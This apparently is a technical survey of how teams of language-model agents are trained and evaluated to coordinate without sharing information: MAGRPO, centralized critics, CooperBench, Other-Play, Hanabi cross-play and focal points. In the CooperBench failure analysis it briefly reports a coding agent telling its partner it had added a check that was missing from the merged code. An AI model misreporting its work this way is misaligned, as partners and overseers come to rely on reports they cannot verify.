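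Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a whole response counts as one action, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 160 tokens per response give an agent about 10⁸⁰⁰ possible actions, too many to score one by one. Training could treat each token as an action, but episodes would then last hundreds of steps, and few checks can usefully score a partly written function.

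An agent's local history consists of its own prompts and responses, but the model can read only a limited number of tokens, called its context window. Once the conversation exceeds this limit, the agent loses part of its history. The proof that a team with one shared reward needs no shared randomness does not cover agents with such limited memory. This probably matters little for the trained teams in the main experiments below, because they work for at most four turns.

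If agent i's response consists of tokens y₁, …, yₘ, its probability is

πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = πᵢ(y₁ | hᵢ) × πᵢ(y₂ | hᵢ, y₁) × … × πᵢ(yₘ | hᵢ, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

An agent can coordinate the parts of its own response in any pattern, because each token can depend on all the tokens before it. But responses that different agents write at the same time follow a product policy, ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), so they are independent of one another given the histories hᵢ.

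In the door game, a single model that names both agents' doors can write "left, left" half the time and "right, right" otherwise. If two copies of the model each name one door, and each is equally likely to pick left or right, they disagree half the time, even if their prompts are identical. The copies could agree by always picking the most likely token or by using the same random seed. But agents with different roles have different prompts, and the same seed may lead them to unrelated choices unless they have learned how to use it.

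Liu and colleagues use a single reward because separate rewards can lead a cooperative team to a poor equilibrium. In their example, a team earns 10 if both agents choose action A, 7 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Suppose the agents split the 10 equally, but an agent that chooses A alone gets 1 and its partner gets 6. If both choose A, either agent can then raise its own reward from 5 to 6 by switching while the other stays, as in the game of chicken, and the team ends up with 7 or less.

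### Training on groups of joint responses

The method in the 2025 paper is Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization, or MAGRPO. It repeats four steps:

1. Each agent writes several responses to its own prompt.
2. The algorithm combines the agents' first responses into one joint response, their second responses into another, and so on, and scores each combination.
3. It subtracts the group's average score from each score to get an advantage.
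4. Each agent makes its responses from above-average combinations more likely and the others less likely.

For a group of G joint responses with total rewards R₁, …, R_G, the advantage of response g is

A_g = R_g − (R₁ + … + R_G)/G

Training pools only the joint scores. Afterward, each agent responds from its own prompts and conversation. Amato identifies this approach as an older decentralized policy gradient method with a baseline computed from the group.

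The shared score does not distinguish one agent's mistakes from the other's. Suppose the helper agent writes two correct functions, and the main agent uses the first correctly, scoring 1, and the second incorrectly, scoring 0. The helper's second function then gets an advantage of −1/2 even though it was correct. Such errors average out with enough samples.

Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO on Python problems that two agents can sensibly divide. Two models with 3 billion parameters each wrote a helper function and a main function, and the trained agents exchanged no messages. The table shows how well the combined code did on the tests, as a percentage of the maximum score:

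| Arrangement | What the main agent knows about the helper's code | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model | It writes all the code | 63.4 |
| The same model after training | It writes all the code | 66.7 |
| Two untrained agents in parallel | Nothing | 40.1 |
| Two untrained agents in sequence | The finished code | 55.2 |
| Two untrained agents with one round of discussion | An earlier draft | 41.9 |
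| MAGRPO, one turn | Nothing | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO, several turns | Error reports | 75.0 |

Letting the main agent read the finished helper function raised the untrained pair's score by about 15 points, so missing information caused part of their difficulty. Training the pair raised the score by 31 points, even though the main agent still could not see the code. Better programming may explain part of this gain, but training improved the single model by only 3 points, so most of the gain seems to come from the agents learning to work with a partner whose code they cannot see.

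For example, the main agent included backup code in case the helper function failed, which makes the missing information less important. Discussion hardly helped the untrained pair because both agents revised at once, each to fit a draft that the other was about to change. Agents in the door game that keep swapping doors have much the same problem. The error reports in the last row can reveal that the helper function does something unexpected, although they are not messages between agents.

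MAGRPO's results on writing tasks are harder to interpret. Two 1.7-billion-parameter models summarized Reddit posts at different levels of detail and scored 94.5% of the maximum, compared with 36.7% for a single 4-billion-parameter model. But only the pair had been trained on this score, which measures length, shared vocabulary and the use of transition words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also trained the larger model in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, and it scored 94.7%, about the same as the best trained pairs. The pairs were still faster, taking about 1.8 seconds per task compared with 4 for the single model.

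### Adding a centralized critic

Group sampling becomes expensive over several turns because each joint response leads to different prompts. If n agents compare K joint responses at every point in an episode of H turns, they must write

nK(K^H − 1)/(K − 1)

responses. For two agents and four turns, this is 60 responses with K = 2 and 680 with K = 4. Smaller groups need fewer responses but give noisier estimates.

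The 2026 paper replaces the group average with a centralized critic, in a method called CoLLM-CC. The critic, another language model, estimates the team's future reward, V(h), from all the agents' histories. It can also receive other information, such as how much of the task is complete. The advantage at turn t is then

A_t = r_t + γV(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t)

so the agents can learn from each turn without waiting for the episode to end. At run time, each agent keeps only its own stored conversation and does not share it with the others. A variant, CoLLM-DC, gives each agent its own critic, which reads only that agent's history.

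The researchers compared these methods on coding and on two building tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. In the first building task, two agents spell out a word such as "ICML", each with different materials. In the second, they build a house while fighting off spiders. Building scores measure how much the finished structure overlaps with the specification. The agents work in parallel and cannot message each other, but automatic tests or a simulated player give them feedback between turns.

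| Method | Code tests passed | Word | House | Health left after spider attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One larger model, trained with a critic | 62.5% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 100.0% |
| Two untrained agents in parallel | 50.0% | 5.9% | 46.1% | 21.8% |
| MAGRPO | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 80.2% |
| CoLLM-DC | 59.1% | 44.6% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| CoLLM-CC | 75.2% | 68.5% | 52.7% | 86.4% |

In coding, MAGRPO and CoLLM-CC ended at almost the same level, but MAGRPO needed about 5,000 training steps to stabilize and CoLLM-CC about 2,000. In the word task, CoLLM-CC's 18-point lead over MAGRPO comes from training, because the agents receive the same kinds of information at run time under both methods. The method with separate critics did worst of the three, probably because each critic had to predict rewards that depended on a partner whose policy kept changing.

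The single model did better on the house and lost no health, since it did not have to guess what a partner would build or attack. The teams' wins over the single model in coding and in the word task are less impressive because it had only one turn, while the teams had four in Minecraft and two in coding.

Researchers disagree about whether a critic is worth the computation it requires. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, published in August 2026, argues that a centralized critic is computationally demanding and unstable at the scale of language models, and uses group-relative training instead. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the critic was the more stable option, but their agents had at most 4 billion parameters.

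Group training can also avoid exponential growth in the number of responses by comparing whole episodes. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large decentralized teams, has the agents complete eight separate episodes of each task and compares the final rewards. For two agents and four turns, this takes 64 responses instead of 680. But every response in a successful episode gets credit, including unhelpful ones.

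### Training agents to track what they cannot see

A long conversation may contain the information an agent needs in a form that is hard to use. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) describes BCMAAC, a method that gives each agent a small additional network to keep a running summary of its situation. The network receives only what the agent has seen or heard from its partner, arranged as a grid or a list of numbers, and passes its summary to the agent's language model.

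During training, the network also learns to predict two things:

- hidden facts about the task, such as which pillars can safely support a bridge;
- the type of action that the partner will take, such as moving or sending a message.

The correct answers come from the environment's hidden state and the record of the finished episode. During training, a centralized critic receives all the agents' summaries. At run time, developers remove the critic and the prediction outputs, and each agent keeps its own language model and summary network. The summary contains no information the agent has not already received, so any benefit comes from making that information easier to use.

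All six test tasks allow messages, and each has two agents based on the same 4-billion-parameter model:

- **Resource gathering:** one agent can collect wood and the other stone and iron, but each sees only the nearby part of a Minecraft map.
- **Bridge building:** the agents start on opposite sides of a gap and must work out which pillars are safe.
- **Cross-lingual search:** one agent searches English sources and the other Chinese ones.
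- **Multi-source search:** one agent reads passages of text and the other reads tables.
- **Phone tools:** one agent can look up information on a simulated phone, and the other can change settings and send messages.
- **File tools:** one agent can search a file system, and the other can edit it.

The table shows success rates, except for the search tasks, where it shows how well the answers matched the correct ones. The "critic only" column shows results for a team trained with a centralized critic but without summaries.

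| Task | One trained agent | Untrained pair | Critic only | Partner predictions | Task predictions | Both (BCMAAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource gathering | 70.1 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Bridge building | 30.1 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Cross-lingual search | 51.9 | 37.3 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Multi-source search | 19.7 | 16.9 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
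| Phone tools | 55.8 | 33.0 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| File tools | 66.9 | 25.3 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

The untrained pairs could send messages too, but they failed every Minecraft episode. In the file task, an editor can move or delete a file only if it learned the file's location on an earlier turn. A single trained agent doing both jobs beat the critic-only team by 8 points on this task. BCMAAC outscored the single agent, although it did not change what the agents could see.

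Predicting the partner's actions helped most in bridge building, where the agents must divide the construction work, while predicting hidden facts helped more in the other five tasks. But every version with predictions also received the specially arranged input, which the critic-only team did not. No version had this input without predictions, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the predictions.

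The tests were also small. Bridge building used three test maps, so the gain of 13.8 points over the critic-only team is less than half a map per run. The gain of 18.3 points with phone tools is about three tasks out of 15. Chen and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs, which reduces the noise from training but does not make the test tasks more varied.

### Parallel work on shared software

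Most coding agents in use have not trained with the partners they work beside. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well pairs of such agents work together on 652 tasks from real software projects. Each agent must add a different feature to the same project. It sees only its own feature's description and works on its own copy of the code, but it can message its partner at any time. The pair succeeds if their changes can be merged and the result passes the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent adds both features.

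Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The gap between pairs and single agents was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Banning messages between the agents made no significant difference to success, although agents that could send messages spent up to 20% of their steps on them.

Messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when both agents change the same lines. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also named more specific files and line numbers. But two changes can merge cleanly and still fail to work together. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the parameter values that both pieces of code had to use.

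On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each new agent adds another feature that can fail. If features failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

### Missing information and unused information

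Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts by pairs and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly described its work, but the other acted as though that work would not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised, or made a promise its partner could not check |
| Communication | 26% | An agent did not share its plans or answer a question, or the exchange broke down in another way |

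In expectation failures, the agent had already received the information it needed but did not use it. Communication failures often leave an agent without information that its partner could have sent. In commitment failures, the partner may act sensibly on a message that turns out to be false. One agent reported that it had added a check to the code, but the check was missing from the merged version. Its partner could not have noticed, because the agents worked on separate copies.

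Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to expectation failures, though they did not test this. Developers train models to be wary of statements they cannot verify, but an agent in this setting has to rely on its partner's reports about code it cannot see.

In a later version of the study, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human programmers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. So separate workspaces and written messages do not by themselves prevent success. Even when each agent could add its own feature alone, the best models failed as a pair about half the time. The later version also lists trouble with version control, the software that tracks and merges changes, as a cause of failure.

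Supplying the missing information separates these causes more directly. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) includes a condition in which each agent receives its partner's requirements word for word and the two can exchange messages. In a reference condition, a single agent does all the work. If the pair does worse than the single agent, the cause cannot be that one agent didn't know what the other had to build. The agents might instead have made incompatible design choices without announcing them, or ignored messages that would have prevented the problem.

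*Relic* (2026) tests whether agents make full use of rules they can read. Its agents first developed shared rules for working together, such as requiring current test results before anyone approves a change to an interface. The researchers then gave these rules to new agents. Agents without the rules passed 25.4% of test cases, agents that could read them passed 34.6%, and agents whose software also enforced them passed 41.2%. The last two groups had the same rules, so the difference suggests that agents that could only read the rules did not always follow them. However, agents under enforcement were also told when they had broken a rule, and the other agents were not.

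### Results with newer models

Splitting work between agents still lowers performance in some tests of models from 2026, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how the agents work together. In *Relic*'s comparison on 47 CooperBench tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair with shared, enforced rules solved 28. The rules removed the pair's disadvantage without a better model, though a two-task lead is too small to show that the pair was better than the single agent. On the full benchmark, *Relic*'s pairs solved 79.1% of the valid tasks, compared with 59.1% for the best earlier system of equal partners and 74.4% for the best earlier system with a lead agent.

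Working in a team can also help models that struggle alone. *TeamBench* (2026) gives agents different roles and prevents them from doing one another's jobs. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of 13 models, completed 37.8% of tasks in a team and 35.6% alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did worse alone, gained 20 points in a team, while GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4 points. One explanation is that dividing the roles helps a model that cannot plan the whole task, but gives a more capable one additional ways to fail.

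*CoCoBench* (2026) tests agents that control bodies in a simulated environment. Messages improved coordination but only partly made up for the loss of a central view of the environment. Average success across all models fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 remained comparatively stable as teams grew, while the much smaller InternVL3.5-8B dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%.

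## Coordinating with unfamiliar partners: conventions and focal points

Agents that train together also learn conventions, which are arbitrary choices that work only if everyone makes the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on. Suppose two companies each train a pair of agents on the door game. One pair learns to always open the left door and the other learns to always open the right door, so both pairs earn the full point. If an agent from one pair is later paired with an agent from the other, they open different doors and earn nothing. They fail because the two training runs produced different conventions, not because they lack information or shared randomness.

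### Self-play and cross-play

An agent's self-play score is what it earns with the partner it trained with, and its cross-play score is what it earns with a partner from another training run. For two agents and two runs, A and B, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define these as

- self-play of run A = V(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴬ);
- cross-play of runs A and B = ½ [V(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴮ) + V(π₁ᴮ, π₂ᴬ)].

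V is the expected total reward, as before. The second line takes an average so that each run plays each role. In the door example, both runs have a self-play score of 1 but their cross-play score is 0, so tests that pair agents only with their training partners cannot reveal the problem.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual formulation, zero-shot coordination, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Agents must work well with an unfamiliar partner from their first meeting. Their developers may agree in advance on a general training method, but not on the policies it produces. Rival makers of self-driving cars are in roughly this position.

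### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two agents each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9.

Agents that train together learn to pick the same lever out of the nine, and they earn 1 every time. Which lever they pick depends on chance events in training, so two agents from different runs match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

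An agent that ignores arbitrary labels cannot tell the nine levers apart, but it can recognize the one that pays 0.9. Two such agents both pick that lever and earn 0.9 every time, even if they have never played together.

| Who meets | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two agents from the same self-play run | 1 |
| Two agents from different self-play runs | 0.11 |
| Two agents that ignore labels | 0.9 |
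| One agent of each kind | 0 |

The odd lever is worth choosing whenever it pays more than 1/9. If all ten levers paid 1, strangers could do no better than pick at random and earn 0.1 on average, so making one lever slightly worse raises what they can earn to 0.9.

The last row of the table shows that ignoring labels helps only if the partner does it too. This is why Hu and colleagues compare training methods rather than individual policies. Their method, Other-Play, maximizes

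E_φ[V(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a random relabeling of the states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, a partner that has learned "lever 3" could end up at any of the nine equal levers, but a partner that has learned the 0.9 lever stays there. Hu and colleagues prove that if both developers use Other-Play, neither can gain by switching to another method alone, and no other such arrangement earns more.

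Other-Play cannot help in the door game, because strangers need some difference between the options to coordinate on and the two doors have none. Swapping the doors leaves the game unchanged, so every policy earns exactly 1/2 with a randomly relabeled partner.

### Hanabi

The standard test of these ideas has been Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Players score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order, and they can give only a limited number of hints. Because hints are scarce, agents that train together give them extra meanings. In one case Hu and colleagues describe, an agent hinted at a particular color to tell its partner to discard its first card, but a partner from another training run took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

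Hu and colleagues trained 12 models with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network's design. SAD was the leading self-play method at the time. The prediction task trained agents to guess whether their own cards were playable.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
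| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores were almost identical, although the first method was nearly useless with unfamiliar partners. Twenty members of a board game club also did better with an agent that used both additions, averaging 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 in self-play but only 17.36 with agents from other training runs. The paper's own method had much smaller gaps between self-play scores and scores with agents from other runs. It trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, which makes private codes harder to form.

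Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) later closed most of the gap with a much simpler change. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, they gave agents a larger bonus for keeping their actions random during training, then had them always take their most likely action afterwards. Raising the bonus coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted two-player cross-play from 15.45 to 24.45 and four-player cross-play from 0.31 to 24.10, with almost no loss in self-play. A strong bonus keeps equivalent options equally likely, so agents cannot settle on an arbitrary convention. Forkel and colleagues prove that in an idealized version of training, a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from every starting point.

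That policy may still be a poor one. The same method would fail in the lever game, for example. While both agents choose almost at random, a lever that gives a reward of 1 is worth slightly more to each of them than the lever that gives 0.9, so they would end up favoring the nine equal levers and would rarely choose the same one. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only with a bonus so large that the agents hardly learned to play.

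Most of these studies used a single program with different random seeds, whereas independent developers would write their own programs. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters by training Other-Play agents for Yokai with 11 versions of the program, which differed in details such as the network's design and the learning rate schedule. The average cross-play score was 4.89 between agents from the same version and 4.85 between agents from different versions. This supports using a single program with different seeds, though only for one method and one game.

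### Policies written as code

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as computer programs. Each model received the rules of a game and had two hours to write a program that would work well with independently written partners. It could test the program only in self-play. In cross-play, the programs outperformed every earlier method compared in the paper, both in Overcooked V2, a cooking game, and in Yokai. On one Overcooked layout, where partners must form a convention while they play, ordinary self-play training had scored 194 with familiar partners and −30 with unfamiliar ones, whereas programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218. Some programs signalled which convention they would use and revised it if the partner did something else.

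Chirra and colleagues also tested Hanabi partners that play like people. One group of bots learned from records of human games, and another bot follows conventions that human players have written down.

| Policy | Partners from other runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot with written conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with a high randomness bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
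| The same model, given the written conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The first row shows that a nearly perfect cross-play score can hold only for partners trained in the same way. The written conventions helped most when the partner was the bot that follows them, and that bot scores only 21.05 with a copy of itself. The last row is for a neural network that was trained in self-play while learning to imitate a program that GPT-6 Astra had written using the conventions.

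Part of this success may come from the models having learned from similar text, which can lead them to write compatible programs independently, much as strangers from one country share customs. Memorized solutions are an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six cooking layouts and the models' programs also worked together on two new ones. The models may still share a sense of what is natural, but Chirra and colleagues do not try to measure how much this contributes.

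When the instruction was to maximize self-play instead of preparing for unfamiliar partners, the more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores and a larger drop in cross-play.

Models that choose their moves directly, without writing and testing a program, have done worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses nine small games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Partners who have agreed on a code can use the light and earn 10. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, guessing from it earns 0 on average, so strangers do better to remove the wall and earn 5.

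In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog". Gemini recognized that the choice was arbitrary but still described its code as the usual one, while GPT-5.2 called the opposite code natural. When Hayler and colleagues gave the agents a shared set of written principles for coordination, the agents consistently took the safe payoff of 5 in this game.

### Focal points

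Other-Play trains agents to ignore labels, but people often coordinate by using them. When two people can win a prize by separately naming the same number from 1 to 100, many choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. They stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

The coordination index measures how well a group agrees. If n people choose among several options and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

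CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The coordination index is the probability that two people picked at random from the group made the same choice. Suppose ten people choose among five options and split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.36. Researchers often multiply it by the number of options so that random choice scores about 1. This group then scores 1.78, and complete agreement would score 5.

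*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with people from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The experiments in each city used 14 multiple-choice questions. Participants either picked an option for themselves, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to make the same choice as a partner. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

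The main comparison pooled seven models from three families. When asked only to pick an option, the models agreed with each other more than people did. This is weak evidence of skill at coordination, because people were free to follow their own tastes and the models' answers varied less. When the task was to guess or coordinate, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

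The models often missed cultural cues. People trying to coordinate on one of five times of the week overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning did not reliably improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. Choosing the first option is a poor rule when each partner may see the options in a different order.

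Models agreed more with others in their own family than with models from other families. If two families each agree completely but on different options, each has a perfect index when scored alone, while a large group drawn evenly from both scores about half that. The table shows the normalized scores on the coordination task that Aharon and colleagues calculated for each family separately. The cultural prompt described the model and its human partner as both being from the city in question.

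| Questions and prompt | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, plain prompt | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, cultural prompt | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, plain prompt | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, cultural prompt | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The cultural prompt also brought the mixed group of models up to or above the human level in both cities. On the question about times of the week, it changed nearly all the models' answers to Saturday night, for a score of 4.74 out of 5. It did not help with a list of four American states and Ontario, where people favored Florida. A different prompt, which recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, led the models to Ontario, and they then agreed with each other about as well as people did.

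Agreement among models is therefore a poor guide to how well they will coordinate with people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed human answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model, the coordination score was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the cultural prompt, the gaps shrank to 0.09 and 0.49.

### What copies of one model share

Copies of one model are the extreme case of a shared family. Given the same prompt, all copies have the same probability distribution over responses. If the model chooses the left of two doors 90% of the time, two copies open the same door with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. They sometimes differ because each copy samples its response independently, without a shared random seed.

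Shared weights can partly substitute for shared randomness. Chance may determine whether a model learns to tend to choose left or right, but after training every copy has the same tendency, as if one coin toss had settled the choice for all of them permanently. Models from separate training runs may have different tendencies because chance acts separately in each run.

Copies of the model still share this preference without a message channel between them, so matching choices are not enough to show that they have exchanged messages. An opponent with its own copy of the model can also find out what the preference is.

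Being copies of the same model does not always help agents coordinate. In the cat-and-dog game, a model must use the same code to send a signal as Alice and to read one as Bob. Gemini 3 Pro did this and coordinated well with itself. Other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information.

Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but when told this it did so only about 5% of the time and turned on the light the rest of the time. Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a consistent idea of the natural code, but do not have one.

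### When copies must choose differently

Similarity becomes a problem when agents need to do different things. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two identical robots and two charging bays, each with room for one robot. The paper argues that the robots will always make the same choice, which is true if they follow the same deterministic rule. If each tosses its own coin, they choose different bays half the time, which is also the limit for identical policies in the XOR game.

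Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, consider two copies with the same prompt choosing among K options. Each copy chooses option k with probability p_k, so they choose the same option with probability Σ_k p_k². This is at least 1/K, the limit that Bugu gives for interchangeable agents, so the copies choose differently with probability at most 1 − 1/K. They can match with certainty, however, by putting all their probability on the same option. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, therefore helps copies choose differently but hurts them when they need to match.

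The limit compounds over several steps. If two copies must divide eight targets in four steps, their chance of success is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

Identical agents with the same seed and prompt make the same choice, so they need something that differs between them to choose differently. If they can exchange one message, each agent can generate a string of random bits and share it, and the agents can then take turns in the order of their strings, as *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains. With ten bits each, two agents have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a tie.

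Without messages, agents can use a public role, but the role's name alone may not be enough. Yuan and colleagues gave two copies of one language model the roles of Leader and Follower and ten steps to take eight targets. Some targets required exactly one agent and others required both at once. The agents could not communicate. The table shows how often they took all eight:

| What the agents were told to do | One agent per target | Both agents per target | Both kinds of target |
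|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Reject arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Predict the partner and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Work out what each target needs, then take the part that fits the role | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

All four teams had the role names, but only the last had a rule for using them to divide the work. The second row uses a check from Hayler and colleagues' written principles. The check protects agents from guessing at a code, but it discourages them from committing to an arbitrary target when any would do.

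In one set of tests, agents predicted each other's choice with more than 90% accuracy when they had to make the same choice, which is where they needed prediction least, but with only about 30% accuracy when they had to make different ones. An agent that expects its copy to go left may decide to go right, but the copy can reason the same way and also go right.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split among 13 models told that their counterpart was the same model. The two players in each pair chose once, without communicating. On a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 the best joint outcome and −1 the worst, several open-weight models scored above 0 when they had to match and below −0.5 when they had to differ. Larger open-weight models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones.

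The two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well even when two copies of the same model had to choose different options. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player number to break the tie, but this is hard to reconcile with the scores. If all the options are equivalent, agents with identical policies cannot score above 0 in such a game, so the two copies must have received different prompts. One copy played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, which would be enough of a difference if the prompts or the payoff table showed each copy which player it was.
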